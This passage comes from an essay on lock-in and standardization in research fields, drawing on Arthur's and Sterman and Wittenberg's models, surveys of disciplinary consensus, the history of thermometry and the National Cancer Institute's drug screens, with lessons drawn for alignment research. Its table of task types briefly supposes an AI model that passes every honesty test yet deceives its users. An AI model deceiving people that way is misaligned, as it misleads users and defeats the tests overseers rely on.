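$$n_A - n_B > \frac{b_S - a_S}{r}$$

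and an R-type chooses B when $n_B - n_A$ exceeds $(a_R - b_R)/r$. Until one of these happens, A's lead goes up or down by one with equal probability, like a running count of heads minus tails. Once it crosses a threshold, every newcomer chooses the same technology and the lead can only grow. A count of this kind always reaches one of its two thresholds eventually, so lock-in is certain and only the winner is in doubt.

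The worse technology can win. Suppose, with invented numbers, that R-types value A at 59 points more than B, S-types value B at 19 points more than A, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 2 points to its value. With equal numbers of each type, A is better by 20 points on average. A locks in once it leads by 10 adopters, and B once it leads by 30. From an even start, A wins with probability $30/(10+30)$, or 75 percent, so B wins a quarter of the time despite being worse on average.

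In the same example, small incentives work only early on. When A leads by 10, an S-type gains just 1 point by choosing A over B, so a subsidy of 2 points would bring her back to B. When A leads by 100, the subsidy has to exceed 181 points. Arthur also found that people's expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in more likely.

If each adopter instead makes a technology less attractive, a technology that gets ahead loses newcomers to its rival, and the two share the market. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out.

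Research approaches can have increasing returns too. Each person who joins one may add code, instruments and known tricks, and may eventually supervise others, as people have done in deep learning. In Zollman's model, people stay with the worse method because they lack evidence, and one good experiment could lead them to switch. In Arthur's model, everyone may know that the other option would be better if they all switched, but nobody gains by switching alone. Only Arthur's case is lock-in in the strict sense, and more experiments would not end it.

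Arthur's model has no escape from lock-in, partly because he assumed that people can't wait, nobody owns a technology, and nobody can lower its price to win early users. In real markets, the owner of a better technology has a reason to fund it through a slow start. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* lists the QWERTY keyboard and the VHS video system as cases where an inferior technology won, but economists dispute the VHS example. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009) argued that breaking out of lock-in takes a third force besides the market and the technology. In research, a funder who pays a whole group to switch at once could be such a force. The funder would have to be patient, because the group would do worse than its colleagues until it had built its own tools.

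### Sterman and Wittenberg's competing paradigms

John Sterman and Jason Wittenberg combined several of these processes in one simulation based on Kuhn's book. In *Path Dependence, Competition, and Succession in the Dynamics of Scientific Revolution* (1999), they concluded that the circumstances of a paradigm's birth largely determine whether it becomes dominant, and that its explanatory power has only a weak effect. Their working paper, *Self-Organization, Competition, and Succession in the Dynamics of Scientific Revolution* (1993), gives the details.

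Each simulated paradigm has a number of practitioners, a stock of solved puzzles, a stock of anomalies, and a level of confidence between 0 and 1. Three feedback loops help whichever paradigm is ahead:

- Confident practitioners spend more of their time on puzzles, so they solve more of them, which raises their confidence.
- Confident practitioners take longer to recognize an unsolved puzzle as an anomaly, so they see fewer reasons for doubt.
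- A large paradigm attracts more recruits, because it has more funding, more students and more say over jobs.

In one run of the model, two new paradigms appeared four years apart while an older one was in crisis. The second had 13 percent more explanatory power and soon had as many practitioners as the first. But the first paradigm's practitioners had spent the four years solving puzzles, so they were slightly more confident, which made their paradigm slightly more attractive to people leaving the old one. Feedback loops magnified this difference until the first paradigm dominated the field and the second died out.

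Sterman and Wittenberg then analysed 1,026 paradigms from 57 runs of 2,000 simulated years each, and only 350 became dominant. A new paradigm's chance of dominance depended on how confident people were in the reigning paradigm when it appeared, and on how many other newcomers there were. With confidence in the old paradigm at 0.5 and average explanatory power, their fitted equation gives a new paradigm about an 89 percent chance of dominance if it is the only challenger, 65 percent if there is one other and 5 percent if there are two others. With one other challenger, quadrupling the new paradigm's explanatory power from 200 to 800 on their scale raises its chance only from about 63 to 72 percent, and the effect of explanatory power was not statistically significant.

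A field in this simulation does eventually escape. The difficulty of new puzzles is

$$D = \frac{SP}{C}$$

where $SP$ is the number of puzzles that the paradigm's practitioners have solved and $C$ is its explanatory power. Success therefore uses a paradigm up. Puzzles take longer to solve, anomalies accumulate, confidence falls, and the loops that helped the paradigm now speed its collapse. One paradigm appeared in year 566, dominated by about 625 and was in crisis by 850. A rival that appeared around year 750, while confidence was still high, lasted only a few years.

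This escape depends on the rising difficulty, which Sterman and Wittenberg assumed when they built the model. The simulated years don't correspond to real ones, so the model can't be used to estimate how long a field would stay stuck. But it suggests a risk in growing quickly. Paradigms that appeared after confidence in the old one had collapsed gained members very fast. The new members applied the ideas widely before anyone had worked them out, ran into anomalies and lost faith. Even powerful paradigms then dominated only briefly. A young field that trains thousands of newcomers in one promising approach might lose faith in it in a similar way.

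### The missing common scale

The researchers in Zollman's model all agree on what counts as a success. They disagree only about which method produces more successes, and anyone can add a colleague's results to her own. Zollman said this assumption was of little concern because a payoff can stand for any experimental outcome. That is reasonable for doctors comparing two treatments for the same disease, but much less so for a pre-paradigmatic field, where schools may disagree about what would count as a solution. If one group of alignment researchers wants fewer harmful answers from a model and another wants a theorem about goal-directed systems, neither can enter the other's results into Bayes' rule as successes or failures. Sterman and Wittenberg's simulation has the same limitation because it compares rival paradigms by their counts of solved puzzles and anomalies.

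Without a common scale, a bad result in one school is less likely to spread through the field. The field stays diverse, though not because anyone is learning from the diversity, and it may never converge. Arthur's kind of lock-in is still possible, because people in his model can want different things. Two schools with different aims can still adopt the same tools because everyone else uses them.

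A benchmark can supply the missing scale, but it may be the wrong one. Suppose again that the new approach succeeds 60 percent of the time at what matters and the old one 50 percent, but that on the benchmark the new approach succeeds only 45 percent of the time and the old one still 50. Similarly, a drug that works on other tumours might do badly in a screen that uses mice with leukaemia. Researchers who follow the same rule as before will drop the better approach about 59 percent of the time after five trials, 72 percent after fifty and 99 percent after five hundred. The extra trials that routine work provides, which protect a field from a hasty mistake when the measure is good, make the mistake almost certain when it is bad.

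## Comparisons between high-consensus and low-consensus disciplines

Disciplines differ a lot in how much their members agree about what counts as success, although most models of early convergence assume agreement. If Kuhn's claim that agreement comes first also holds for routine work, physicists and chemists should divide up and delegate more of their research than sociologists and political scientists do. They do seem to delegate more, but it is much less clear that agreement is the reason.

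### Lodahl and Gordon's survey

The best-known comparison is Janice Lodahl and Gerald Gordon's survey, *The Structure of Scientific Fields and the Functioning of University Graduate Departments* (1972). *Barriers to the Advance of Organizational Science* (1993), by Jeffrey Pfeffer, who studies organizations at Stanford, reviews it and the research that followed. According to Pfeffer, the survey covered professors and department chairs from 20 departments in physics, chemistry, sociology and political science.

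Lodahl and Gordon defined "paradigm development" as how certain a field's members are about which methods, courses and questions will advance knowledge. To measure it, they asked people to rank seven fields (the four in the survey plus biology, economics and psychology) by the "amount of consensus over paradigms (law, theory, and methodology)". The respondents largely agreed on the ranking, and political science came last.

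The social scientists reported less agreement than the physical scientists about what courses should contain and what a graduate degree should require. The physical scientists also wanted and used more graduate assistants. Pfeffer cites a later analysis he did with Nancy Langton, in which a field's level of paradigm development was the most important factor in whether people worked alone, with one or two others, or in a larger group.

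The use of assistants is the nearest thing to routine work in this evidence, but it isn't very near, because an assistant can take over part of a project and still need a lot of supervision. *Disciplinary Differences in Norwegian Graduate Education* (2000) found that "hard" fields use a directed model of supervision and that their students finish sooner than those in the humanities and social sciences. Agreement may therefore let professors give students well-defined pieces of work while still supervising them.

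Asking people to rank fields also measures perceived consensus, which may partly reflect prestige. Other researchers therefore looked for signs that don't depend on opinion. One was the length of a department's longest chain of prerequisite courses, since a long chain requires teachers to agree on what comes first. Another was the length of dissertation abstracts, since people who share a vocabulary have less to explain. A scale built from such signs correlated above 0.8 with the survey's ranking. That is a strong correlation, but with only seven fields, a correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.97.

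Stephen Cole's *The Hierarchy of the Sciences?* (1983) raises a more basic difficulty by separating a field's core, the settled knowledge in its textbooks, from its research frontier, where people are still evaluating new work. Physicists agree far more than sociologists about their field's core, but Cole found no systematic difference between the natural and social sciences in how much researchers agreed at the frontier. Lodahl and Gordon's results on teaching are mostly about the core, whereas the research someone would want to delegate is at the frontier.

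Journal decisions suggest that Cole overstated his case. Lowell Hargens found in 1988 that journals typically accepted 60 percent or more of submissions in the physical and biological sciences, but 20 percent or less in sociology, psychology, anthropology and political science. A shortage of space in social science journals probably doesn't explain the gap, because large changes in the number of submissions barely affected rejection rates at the 30 journals Hargens followed over time. This evidence isn't quite conclusive, since editors' standards could differ for reasons other than consensus.

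### Two accounts of when work can be routine

Organization theorists have asked what makes any kind of work routine. In *A Framework for the Comparative Analysis of Organizations* (1967), the sociologist Charles Perrow classified work by two properties. The first is how many exceptions people meet, meaning cases that the usual steps don't cover. The second is whether people can analyse an exception through a known, logical search or have to rely on experience and guesswork. Perrow named the four types below, but the research examples are only illustrations.

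| | Few exceptions | Many exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions are analysable | Routine: counting bacteria in samples of tap water | Engineering: choosing statistical tests for many different laboratories |
| Exceptions are not analysable | Craft: copying the TEA laser in the early 1970s | Non-routine: finding out why a model that passed every honesty test deceives its users |

The water technician rarely sees an unusual result, and when she does, she can check the incubator's temperature and rerun the test. The person investigating the deceptive model may get unexpected results at every step and has no manual for tracing their causes.

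Agreement on theory isn't one of Perrow's two properties. A good theory can help with both, since people who have one know what to expect and where to look when something else happens. But a reliable instrument or long experience with the same task can help with both too. His grid classifies tasks rather than disciplines, so a deeply divided field can still contain some routine work.

Richard Whitley applied similar ideas to whole sciences in *The Intellectual and Social Organization of the Sciences* (1984). He used two main dimensions, task uncertainty and mutual dependence, and divided each in two. Task uncertainty is technical when researchers can't count on their methods to give clear, repeatable results, and strategic when they disagree about which problems are important. Functional dependence is the degree to which researchers need one another's results and procedures to do competent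 work, and strategic dependence is the degree to which they have to persuade the same colleagues that their problems matter.

In an earlier essay that Pfeffer quotes, Whitley argued that when task outcomes are predictable, people can plan the work in advance, give workers specialized full-time roles and coordinate the results through a hierarchy. When outcomes are uncertain, the work depends more on local circumstances, and programmes that direct research across several employers are rarer. He also noted that researchers in a field can share standardized techniques and still disagree about what their results mean. He thought this was true of much biomedical research, which had dependable methods but no single agreed set of priorities.

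On this account, the strong claim conflates technical uncertainty with uncertainty about priorities. A group needs low technical uncertainty to make its work routine, but it doesn't need the whole field to agree on priorities. Mutual dependence is more relevant to the weak claim. If nobody outside a group needs its results, the group can produce them efficiently without contributing anything lasting.

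### Team size and equipment

John Walsh and You-Na Lee studied research teams directly in *The Bureaucratization of Science* (2015), using "bureaucratization" to mean the kind of structure that sociologists find in large offices and factories. Their later slides, *Rethinking Science as a Vocation*, summarize the main result, which is that larger teams have more division of labour, standardization and hierarchy, and are also more decentralized. This is as one would expect from ordinary organizations, since a large group can't settle everything by talking and needs written procedures and someone to coordinate the work.

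Walsh also blames competition for grants. He told Georgia Tech that there is "very strong pressure to be good and to be fast", which pushes laboratories to divide labour much as factories did.

So team size explains standardization more directly than consensus does, but it doesn't rule consensus out. If researchers who agree with each other find it easier to form large teams, as Pfeffer and Langton's result suggests, then consensus could lead to standardization by increasing team size. Expensive equipment could also increase team size, because many people have to share a telescope or a particle accelerator whether or not they agree about theory. Neither study separates these possibilities.

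Mathematics and political science are more informative comparisons, because in them large-scale research and high consensus do not occur together. Mathematicians agree almost completely about what counts as a proof, but they mostly work alone or in small groups, with few assistants and very little routine, so agreement is clearly not enough to make research routine. Political science had the least consensus of the seven fields in Lodahl and Gordon's ranking, but it has had one of the most routine operations in the social sciences since 1948. In the American election studies, which began at the University of Michigan, trained interviewers asked a sample of voters fixed questions. Political scientists who explained votes by social group, party loyalty or self-interest could all use the answers, and the interviewers didn't need to know which explanation was right.

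This case is very close to a counterexample to the strong claim, and the ranking establishes the lack of consensus independently of how the field organized its work. It doesn't count against the weak claim, because the people who designed the surveys could imitate existing solutions to problems such as how to draw a nationally representative sample.

Standardized teams also have drawbacks. Lee and Walsh report that over half of the scientists in recent cohorts are "supporting scientists", specialists who contribute to other people's projects and may not be able to carry out a whole project themselves. They also say that dividing labour to raise output increases errors and misconduct, partly because nobody sees the whole project. They recommend rotating jobs and having one person check another's work. If a field is short of people who can set a plan, training mainly specialists would not fix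 the shortage.

### Collins on research equipment

In *Why the Social Sciences Won't Become High-Consensus, Rapid-Discovery Science* (1994), the sociologist Randall Collins argued that fast discovery comes from lineages of research equipment, and that agreement follows discovery. He thought Kuhn's readers had the order wrong.

The process starts when researchers adopt a device that already produces some effect and modify it, often without much theory, so that it produces something new. Others copy the modified device and change it again. A new discovery brings more prestige than another argument about the last one, so ambitious researchers stop disputing old results and pursue new ones. The old results become consensus largely because nobody important still disputes them.

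The air pump, which Robert Boyle was using by 1659, is a good example. Better pumps eventually made it possible to remove nearly all the gas from a glass tube. Wilhelm Röntgen was passing electricity through such a tube in 1895 when he discovered X-rays, which no theory had led him to look for. Experiments with these tubes also led to the discovery of the electron in 1897.

Collins argued that the social sciences' problem is that they have no lineage of equipment that reliably produces new phenomena. He denied that they lack data or a scientific attitude, or that politics is their main handicap. He thought recordings of everyday conversation and work on artificial intelligence might eventually provide such a lineage.

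The Leyden jar fits Collins's account quite well, since it spread before researchers agreed on a theory of electricity, but Coulomb's theory-driven measurements fit Kuhn's account better. Collins's mechanism is a plausible explanation of how researchers discover new effects, but a less plausible one of how they measure them.

Shared equipment doesn't always produce agreement either. In *Variability in the Analysis of a Single Neuroimaging Dataset by Many Teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same brain scans and asked them to test the same nine hypotheses. No two teams analysed the data the same way, and their conclusions about several hypotheses conflicted. Brain scanners are as good an example as the human sciences have of equipment continually developed from earlier equipment, but they don't determine how researchers should interpret the scans.

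If Collins is right, alignment researchers shouldn't wait for agreement on what alignment is before they build and share instruments. But his argument implies only that the instruments will keep producing new phenomena and that people will agree about them. The phenomena may not be the ones that matter for making AI systems safe, and this matters to researchers who chose their field because of a practical problem.

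### Why the comparisons don't identify a cause

Kuhn and Collins can both explain why physicists agree more and discover things faster, so the correlation doesn't favor either explanation. Pfeffer describes feedback that makes it even harder to choose between them. Lodahl and Gordon found that physical scientists got more money than social scientists, both from their universities and from outside, even after adjusting for the size and quality of departments. Money pays for assistants and larger projects, which produce more results. Those results bring in more money and probably increase agreement. A comparison of the fields at a single point in time finds funding, results and agreement together, so it can't show which came first.

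Subject matter could also explain the differences between disciplines, since people may be harder to predict than particles. Pfeffer answers that economists study people too and still agree far more than sociologists do. This is a fair point, though economists may have reached that agreement partly by leaving out whatever their models couldn't handle.

Some of the measures are circular as well. Pfeffer treats the use of graduate assistants as a sign of paradigm development, so his measure can't test whether paradigm development leads people to use assistants. Bibliometric studies, which look for patterns in large numbers of publications, can have the same problem. In *Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences* (2013), Daniele Fanelli and Wolfgang Glänzel compared nearly 29,000 papers in 12 disciplines and found broadly the expected order from physical to social sciences. But they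 counted the number of authors on a paper as one sign of consensus, so that measure can't test whether consensus produces large teams.

Evans, Gomez and McFarland (2016), in *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text*, avoided this by using only the language of published articles. They took the concepts of consensus and rapid discovery from Collins and measured each separately in eight disciplines. The natural sciences generally differed from the social sciences in the expected way, although some disciplines were out of order. Separate measures are an improvement because Kuhn's account implies that agreement in a field should rise before discovery speeds up, and Collins's implies the reverse. But a ranking of disciplines doesn't show which came first, and the language of an article reveals little about how routine the work behind it was.

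Gläser (2018), in *Accounting for field-specific research practices in surveys*, says that to establish this kind of large-scale effect, researchers have to identify a change and then trace it to its cause. To do this for routine work, they would have to follow individual fields for decades, ideally including some where agreement, money and equipment arrived at different times.

### Pfeffer, Van Maanen and enforced agreement

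In a 1992 address to the Academy of Management, which became his 1993 paper, Pfeffer nevertheless warned organizational researchers that their field was too divided to accumulate knowledge and that economists might take it over. Webster and Starbuck (1988), in *Theory Building in Industrial and Organizational Psychology*, had already urged psychologists who study work to adopt a paradigm and enforce it.

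Pfeffer suspected that economists and political scientists had done roughly what Kuhn said a field can't do, which is legislate its way to maturity. He thought a close-knit group had taken over positions of power in each discipline and imposed its views, sometimes secretly. In his account, elites controlled the journals, applied common standards of method, and kept the best jobs for people who conformed. He still thought researchers could use many theories and methods, provided they agreed on the fundamental questions and on how to settle disputes. But this means fixing the problem framing and leaving the rest open, and the lock-in claim is a warning about that kind of standardization.

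A year later, John Van Maanen, an ethnographer of organizations at MIT, used his own address to argue against Pfeffer. In *Style as Theory*, Van Maanen (1995) objected to a "call to draw in our topical and theoretical borders". His main example was Karl Weick, an influential theorist who wrote rambling, literary essays full of paradox and often avoided explicit definitions. A field that enforced uniform standards would have had trouble accommodating Weick. According to AcaWiki's *Style as theory*, Van Maanen also argued that theories of organization help create the organizations they describe, and so are too important to leave to a few self-appointed experts.

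Pfeffer (1995), in *Mortality, Reproducibility, and the Persistence of Styles of Theory*, complained that Van Maanen had replaced argument with rhetoric and made a caricature of normal science. The complaint has some merit. The example of one admired essayist shows what a field might lose under uniform standards, but not that a field without them produces more knowledge that later researchers use. However, Pfeffer had shown only that fields with more agreement tend to do better on several measures, not that enforcing uniform standards works.

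Pfeffer's best evidence is about change within fields. Political science adopted many of the methods and assumptions of economics from the 1960s, and Pfeffer thought that by 1993 it was probably among the more unified social sciences. That unity proved less secure than it looked in 2000, when an anonymous email signed "Mr. Perestroika" started a revolt by political scientists who objected to the dominance of statistical and mathematical work in their leading journal. The approach taken from economics had lasted for decades, but people still resisted it, and many of its opponents felt shut out.

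Pfeffer also gives a smaller example that is more useful for alignment. Population ecology, a branch of organization studies that examines how kinds of organization spread and die out, had far more agreement than the field around it. Its members used the same statistical method and usually the same computer program, and they agreed on which problems came next. They hurried to publish because their results would soon be out of date. This is Pfeffer's impression, not a measurement, but it looks very much like normal science, and it developed without anyone unifying organization studies first.

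A field can also narrow without anyone trying to enforce a paradigm. According to an article on Social Science Space, papers in science and technology studies, which examines how scientists work, have come to follow the same structure, with a separate methods section and a small set of accepted ways to collect data. Interviews with 74 scholars showed that the standard format makes research and publishing easier for them. Interviews, ethnography and documents remain in use, while archival work has become steadily rarer.

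## Research programmes that standardized before the theory was settled

The history of a single programme, unlike a comparison of disciplines, can show whether agreement or standards came first, because historians usually know the dates. In the four cases below, people set common standards while they still disagreed about the underlying theory, and enough time has passed to see what became of their work.

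### Thermometers before a theory of heat

In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each thermometer maker used his own standard, so nobody could tell what the degrees meant. In his book *Inventing Temperature*, the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how this changed. NYU's course slides on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, reproduce many of his tables.

A thermometer maker needs fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. People tried melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the hottest water a hand could bear if held still. The freezing and boiling of water gradually became standard during the eighteenth century, but no agreed theory of heat guided the choice. Many people believed heat was a fluid called caloric, but they disagreed about what a thermometer measured. Followers of William Irvine thought temperature depended on all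 the caloric in a body and on the body's capacity to hold it, while followers of Antoine Lavoisier thought some caloric combined with matter and had no effect on a thermometer.

People used the temperature of steam from boiling water as a fixed point for thermometers for about a century before anyone knew why it was steady. The temperature of the boiling water itself was less reliable than it seemed. Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air, after which the water boiled at 112.2°C. In 1776 the Royal Society of London set up a committee on the problem. It recommended a standard air pressure, and Henry Cavendish argued for putting the thermometer in the steam instead of the water. This worked well. In 1842 François Marcet found that even when water boiled at over 105°C, the steam was only a few tenths of a degree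 above 100. Around 1880 John Aitken discovered that steam is steady only because ordinary air contains dust, on which vapour can condense.

Fixed points settle only the two ends of the scale. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol thermometer marked in the same way reads 44 and a water thermometer reads 26. Nobody could tell which was right simply by checking. The maker needs a law $X = f(Y)$ to convert the height of the liquid, $Y$, into temperature, $X$, but he would have to know $X$ already to test the law.

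De Luc tried to get around this by mixing hot and cold water. Equal amounts at 0 and 100 degrees should give a mixture at 50, and other proportions should give other known temperatures. Where he calculated 40 degrees, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so he chose mercury. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming, which was part of the theory in dispute. The chemist John Dalton, who followed Irvine, thought the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, and a follower of Lavoisier thought they were colder.

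In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another, a test he called comparability, which didn't depend on any theory of heat. Mercury thermometers failed it. NYU's slides show that when an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass read 354. Air thermometers filled with air at different densities stayed within 0.3 of a degree of each other up to about 340 degrees. From then on, Regnault used only air thermometers for temperatures above 100 degrees.

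The comparability test can rule out a bad thermometer, but passing it doesn't prove that a thermometer is right. If two types of thermometer had each passed but disagreed, Regnault would have had no way to choose between them. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* adds that he could always have varied something else, so at some point he had to judge that he had done enough.

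### Epistemic iteration

Chang calls this kind of progress "epistemic iteration". Researchers start with a standard that they know may be imperfect, use it to learn more, and then use what they have learned to correct it. People first trusted instruments that showed differences in heat because these mostly agreed with touch. But lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has just been in hot water and warm to a hand that has just been in cold. An instrument gives the lukewarm water a single reading, so people came to use instruments to correct touch.

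An experiment of Daniel Fahrenheit's shows how repetition can remove an error. He wanted the temperature of a mixture of two fluids, but the vessel's own temperature affected the result. He could have avoided this by starting with the vessel at the temperature of the mixture, which was exactly what he didn't know. NYU's slides give Chang's solution, which is to guess the vessel's temperature, measure the mixture, reset the vessel to the measured value and repeat. If the fluids would reach $T^*$ by themselves, and it takes $C$ units of heat to warm them by a degree and $w$ to warm the vessel, then each reading depends on the one before:

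$$T_{n+1} - T^* = \frac{w}{C+w}\,(T_n - T^*)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $T^*$ is 60 degrees, the vessel needs a tenth as much heat as the fluids, and the first guess is 50. The readings are then 59.09, 59.92 and 59.99. Each round divides the error by eleven, and the experimenter doesn't need to know $T^*$ in advance.

This works because the vessel's error changes from one round to the next. Iteration corrects only errors that make the results disagree, so if the thermometer itself reads two degrees too high, every round will include those two degrees and the readings will settle on the wrong value.

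The pottery manufacturer Josiah Wedgwood lost his standard for measuring the heat of kilns through disagreement of this kind. He measured how much small pieces of clay shrank, while his critics used other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. Each of these methods was as poorly founded as his, and their main strength, according to NYU, was that they agreed with each other. The critics were right that Wedgwood's temperatures were far too high, but methods that shared a flaw could also have agreed.

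Standardizing thermometry committed researchers to very little besides the scale. Regnault had to assume that a body has only one temperature at a time, which no experiment had established, but neither caloric school had to give up any of its views to use his instrument. Once physicists had a better theory, they could revise the standard fairly easily. In 1854 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined the ratio of two temperatures as the ratio of the heat that an ideal engine takes in at one to the heat that it gives out at the other. Nobody can build an ideal engine, so experimenters kept their gas thermometers and calculated small corrections. Under the present definition, the boiling point of water is measured rather than fixed at 100°C, and at standard pressure it is about 99.97°C.

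Early temperature recording is a good counterexample to the strong claim. Observers read thermometers by known steps long before anyone agreed what heat was, and climatologists still use a record of temperatures in central England that begins in 1659. Early recording also comes close to counting against the weak claim, since the first observers hardly had a solved problem to imitate. But later climatologists had to do skilled work to make the oldest readings usable.

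Researchers in less settled fields have taken up the case. Lavelle (2023), in *Growth From Uncertainty*, applies epistemic iteration to the study of infant cognition, where many findings have failed to replicate, and argues that a research programme can advance despite this. Psychologists face a somewhat harder problem than Regnault, who could see at once that two thermometers disagreed, because they often have to argue about whether two studies measured the same thing. In the review *on inventing temperature and the realness of properties*, an employee of METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, describes running a book club there on Chang's book. METR's task is also harder than Regnault's in at least one respect, because AI systems are changing while it learns to measure them.

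### The mouse leukaemia screen

In 1955 the US National Cancer Institute began a large search for cancer drugs. Doctors already had a few drugs that gave children with leukaemia temporary remissions. But the cancer researcher Harold Varmus has written that, at the time of those early treatments, people knew little about what causes cancer or how a normal cell becomes a cancer cell. With no theory for picking out promising chemicals, the institute tested as many as it could on mice.

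The main test used L1210, a line of leukaemia cells from a mouse whose skin researchers had painted with a carcinogen. Technicians injected a set number of these cells into healthy mice of the same inbred strain, gave some of the mice the compound and counted the days until they died. The score was

$$T/C = 100 \times \frac{\text{median survival of treated mice}}{\text{median survival of untreated mice}}$$

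and a compound generally needed about 125 to count as active. If untreated mice died after 8 days, treated mice had to last 10. With a fixed task, fixed material and a fixed score, this was a benchmark in all but name, and a technician needed no view about the nature of cancer to run it.

The institute screened several hundred thousand compounds over three decades. NCI's *Mouse L1210 leukemia model* says that the screen had some success with human leukaemias and lymphomas between 1955 and 1975. The institute helped to discover or develop 20 of the 21 small-molecule cancer drugs that American regulators approved in that period, but the screen did not find all 20. The chemist Charles Heidelberger, for example, designed fluorouracil after noticing that rat tumours take up unusual amounts of uracil, one of the building blocks of RNA.

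The mice also produced general knowledge about treatment. DIA Global Forum's *Evolution of Cancer Modeling Drives Drug Discovery* lists principles that researchers learned from mouse tumours between 1965 and 1970 and that still apply, including the principle that a cure requires killing every tumour cell. Howard Skipper, who worked on L1210 in Alabama, found that a given dose kills a constant fraction of the cells and not a constant number. If each dose kills a fraction $k$ and no cells grow back between doses, the number left after $n$ doses is

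$$N_n = N_0(1-k)^n$$

When $k$ is 99.9 percent, a billion cells fall to a million after one dose, a thousand after two and about one after three. A doctor who stops as soon as the cancer is undetectable may therefore leave enough cells for it to return. This argument remained in use after the screen ended, and it gave doctors a reason to repeat treatment in patients who seemed well.

The screen was biased towards drugs for leukaemia. L1210 cells divide quickly and nearly all at once, so a compound that kills dividing cells does well against them. But many cells in solid tumours, such as those of the colon or lung, are not dividing. Taxol, a compound from the bark of the Pacific yew, was only modestly effective against the mouse leukaemias. The institute took it seriously in the mid-1970s after it did well against a mouse melanoma, and it later became a standard drug for ovarian and breast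 cancer.

Doctors found out when a compound passed the mouse test and then failed in patients. But a compound that failed the mouse test usually never reached a patient, so nobody learned whether it would have worked. If ten compounds in a collection would shrink colon tumours and only two of them also killed mouse leukaemia cells, doctors could discover those two in trials but would have no hint of the other eight. The same asymmetry keeps researchers in Zollman's models from returning to a good method they have dropped, and here the screening procedure created it.

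The institute noticed the poor results with solid tumours and changed the screen more than once. In the mid-1970s it made P388, a more sensitive mouse leukaemia, the first test and added a panel of solid tumours as the second. But only compounds that worked on P388 reached the panel, so the bias largely remained. This looks like mild lock-in. The institute was already using better-suited tests, but it still screened first with a mouse leukaemia because that was quick and cheap.

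In the mid-1980s Michael Boyd, who ran the drug development programme, proposed replacing the mice with human tumour cells grown in dishes. The Cancer Letter, a trade newsletter, reported that a committee of advisers told the institute to go slowly, begin with two or three diseases and run the new screen alongside P388. The comparison would have shown which compounds each test missed. Budget cuts ended large-scale P388 screening in early 1987, so the switch went ahead without much of the evidence the advisers wanted.

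The new screen took about five years to build, and NCI says it persisted because of dissatisfaction with the earlier animal tests. From April 1990, the screen tested up to 3,000 compounds a year on 60 human cell lines from leukaemia, melanoma and cancers of seven organs. The aim, according to *Feasibility of a high-flux anticancer drug screen* (1991), was to find compounds that act against particular cell lines or types of tumour. *NCI-60 Cell Line Screening* (2016) calls the screen a controversial departure at the time.

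The screen had its own bias, because the institute chose the cell lines partly for convenience. NCI's *Human tumor cell line assay adopted as primary screen* says that the institute selected those that behaved best in the test. But the screen gave more information than a single survival score. Boyd and Paull (1995), in *Some practical considerations and applications*, report that each compound produced a highly reproducible pattern of stronger and weaker effects across the 60 lines. Researchers could compare a new compound's pattern with those of known drugs and guess how it worked. This is how they recognized that halichondrin B, a compound from a sea sponge, stops cells dividing. A synthetic relative of it became a breast cancer drug in 2010.

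*NCI Developing Mouse Models To Succeed NCI-60 Cell Lines* (Ong, 2016) reported that the NCI-60 panel might be nearing its end, as the institute developed mouse models by implanting patients' tumours. NCI still describes the panel as a workhorse and has used it to test about 5,000 pairs of approved drugs.

### The Special Virus Cancer Program

While its contractors were testing compounds on mice, the institute was looking for the cause of cancer. By the early 1960s researchers knew of several viruses that cause cancer in animals, but nobody had shown that a virus causes cancer in people. The sociologist Joan Fujimura says in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988) that the institute set up its virus programme in 1964 on the premise that many human cancers are caused by viruses.

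Officials planned the work with what they called the "convergence technique". Louis Carrese and Carl Baker developed it at the institute by adapting systems planning, a way of managing large engineering projects. Planners wrote down the final goal and worked backwards through the results needed to reach it. They then arranged these results in phases, set criteria for moving from one phase to the next, and matched contracts to each phase. Roughly, the programme's contractors were to detect a virus in human tumours, grow it in quantity, show that it caused the disease and develop a vaccine. Many approaches could run side by side early on, and were supposed to converge as results came in.

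A plan like this standardizes the problem framing. Every phase after the first depended on the existence of a human cancer virus that the methods could detect. The programme also standardized its materials, supplying contractors with uniform viruses, cells, reagents and animals.

By 1973 so many scientists had complained about the programme that the institute's advisory board asked Norton Zinder, a geneticist at Rockefeller University, to lead a review. The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants* summarized his committee's findings in March 1974. In fiscal 1972 the programme spent \$42 million on 131 contracts, an average of about \$320,000 each. The National Institutes of Health, the institute's parent body, spent \$120 million on 2,000 virology grants, or about \$60,000 each. Most members of the groups that reviewed the contracts held generous contracts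 themselves, and until June 1973 contractors often sat on the committee that reviewed their own work. Contracts were renewed almost automatically, which the committee thought partly explained why some of the research was poor. Scientists outside the programme sometimes couldn't get its reagents.

The committee wrote that the programme's direct targets had become "fuzzy" since 1964 while its funding kept growing, and that it seemed to have become "an end in itself". The committee still called a viral cause for some human cancers probable, said that most scientists agreed, and found the amount of money appropriate. It wanted the institute to end every existing contract within three years, open the competition to everyone and give outsiders a majority on review groups. It also wanted the programme to keep supplying standardized materials and to offer them to any scientist with a good use for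 them.

So the programme's best-known critics attacked its management but accepted its central assumption. Because independent scientists also found that assumption plausible, the programme is a less clear example than it first appears of contracts keeping a wrong framing in place. The contracts did make it harder to respond when the evidence stayed thin. Several promising human candidates turned out to be animal viruses that had contaminated laboratory cultures, but failing to find a virus never proves that none exists, so a contractor could always say that the search needed more time.

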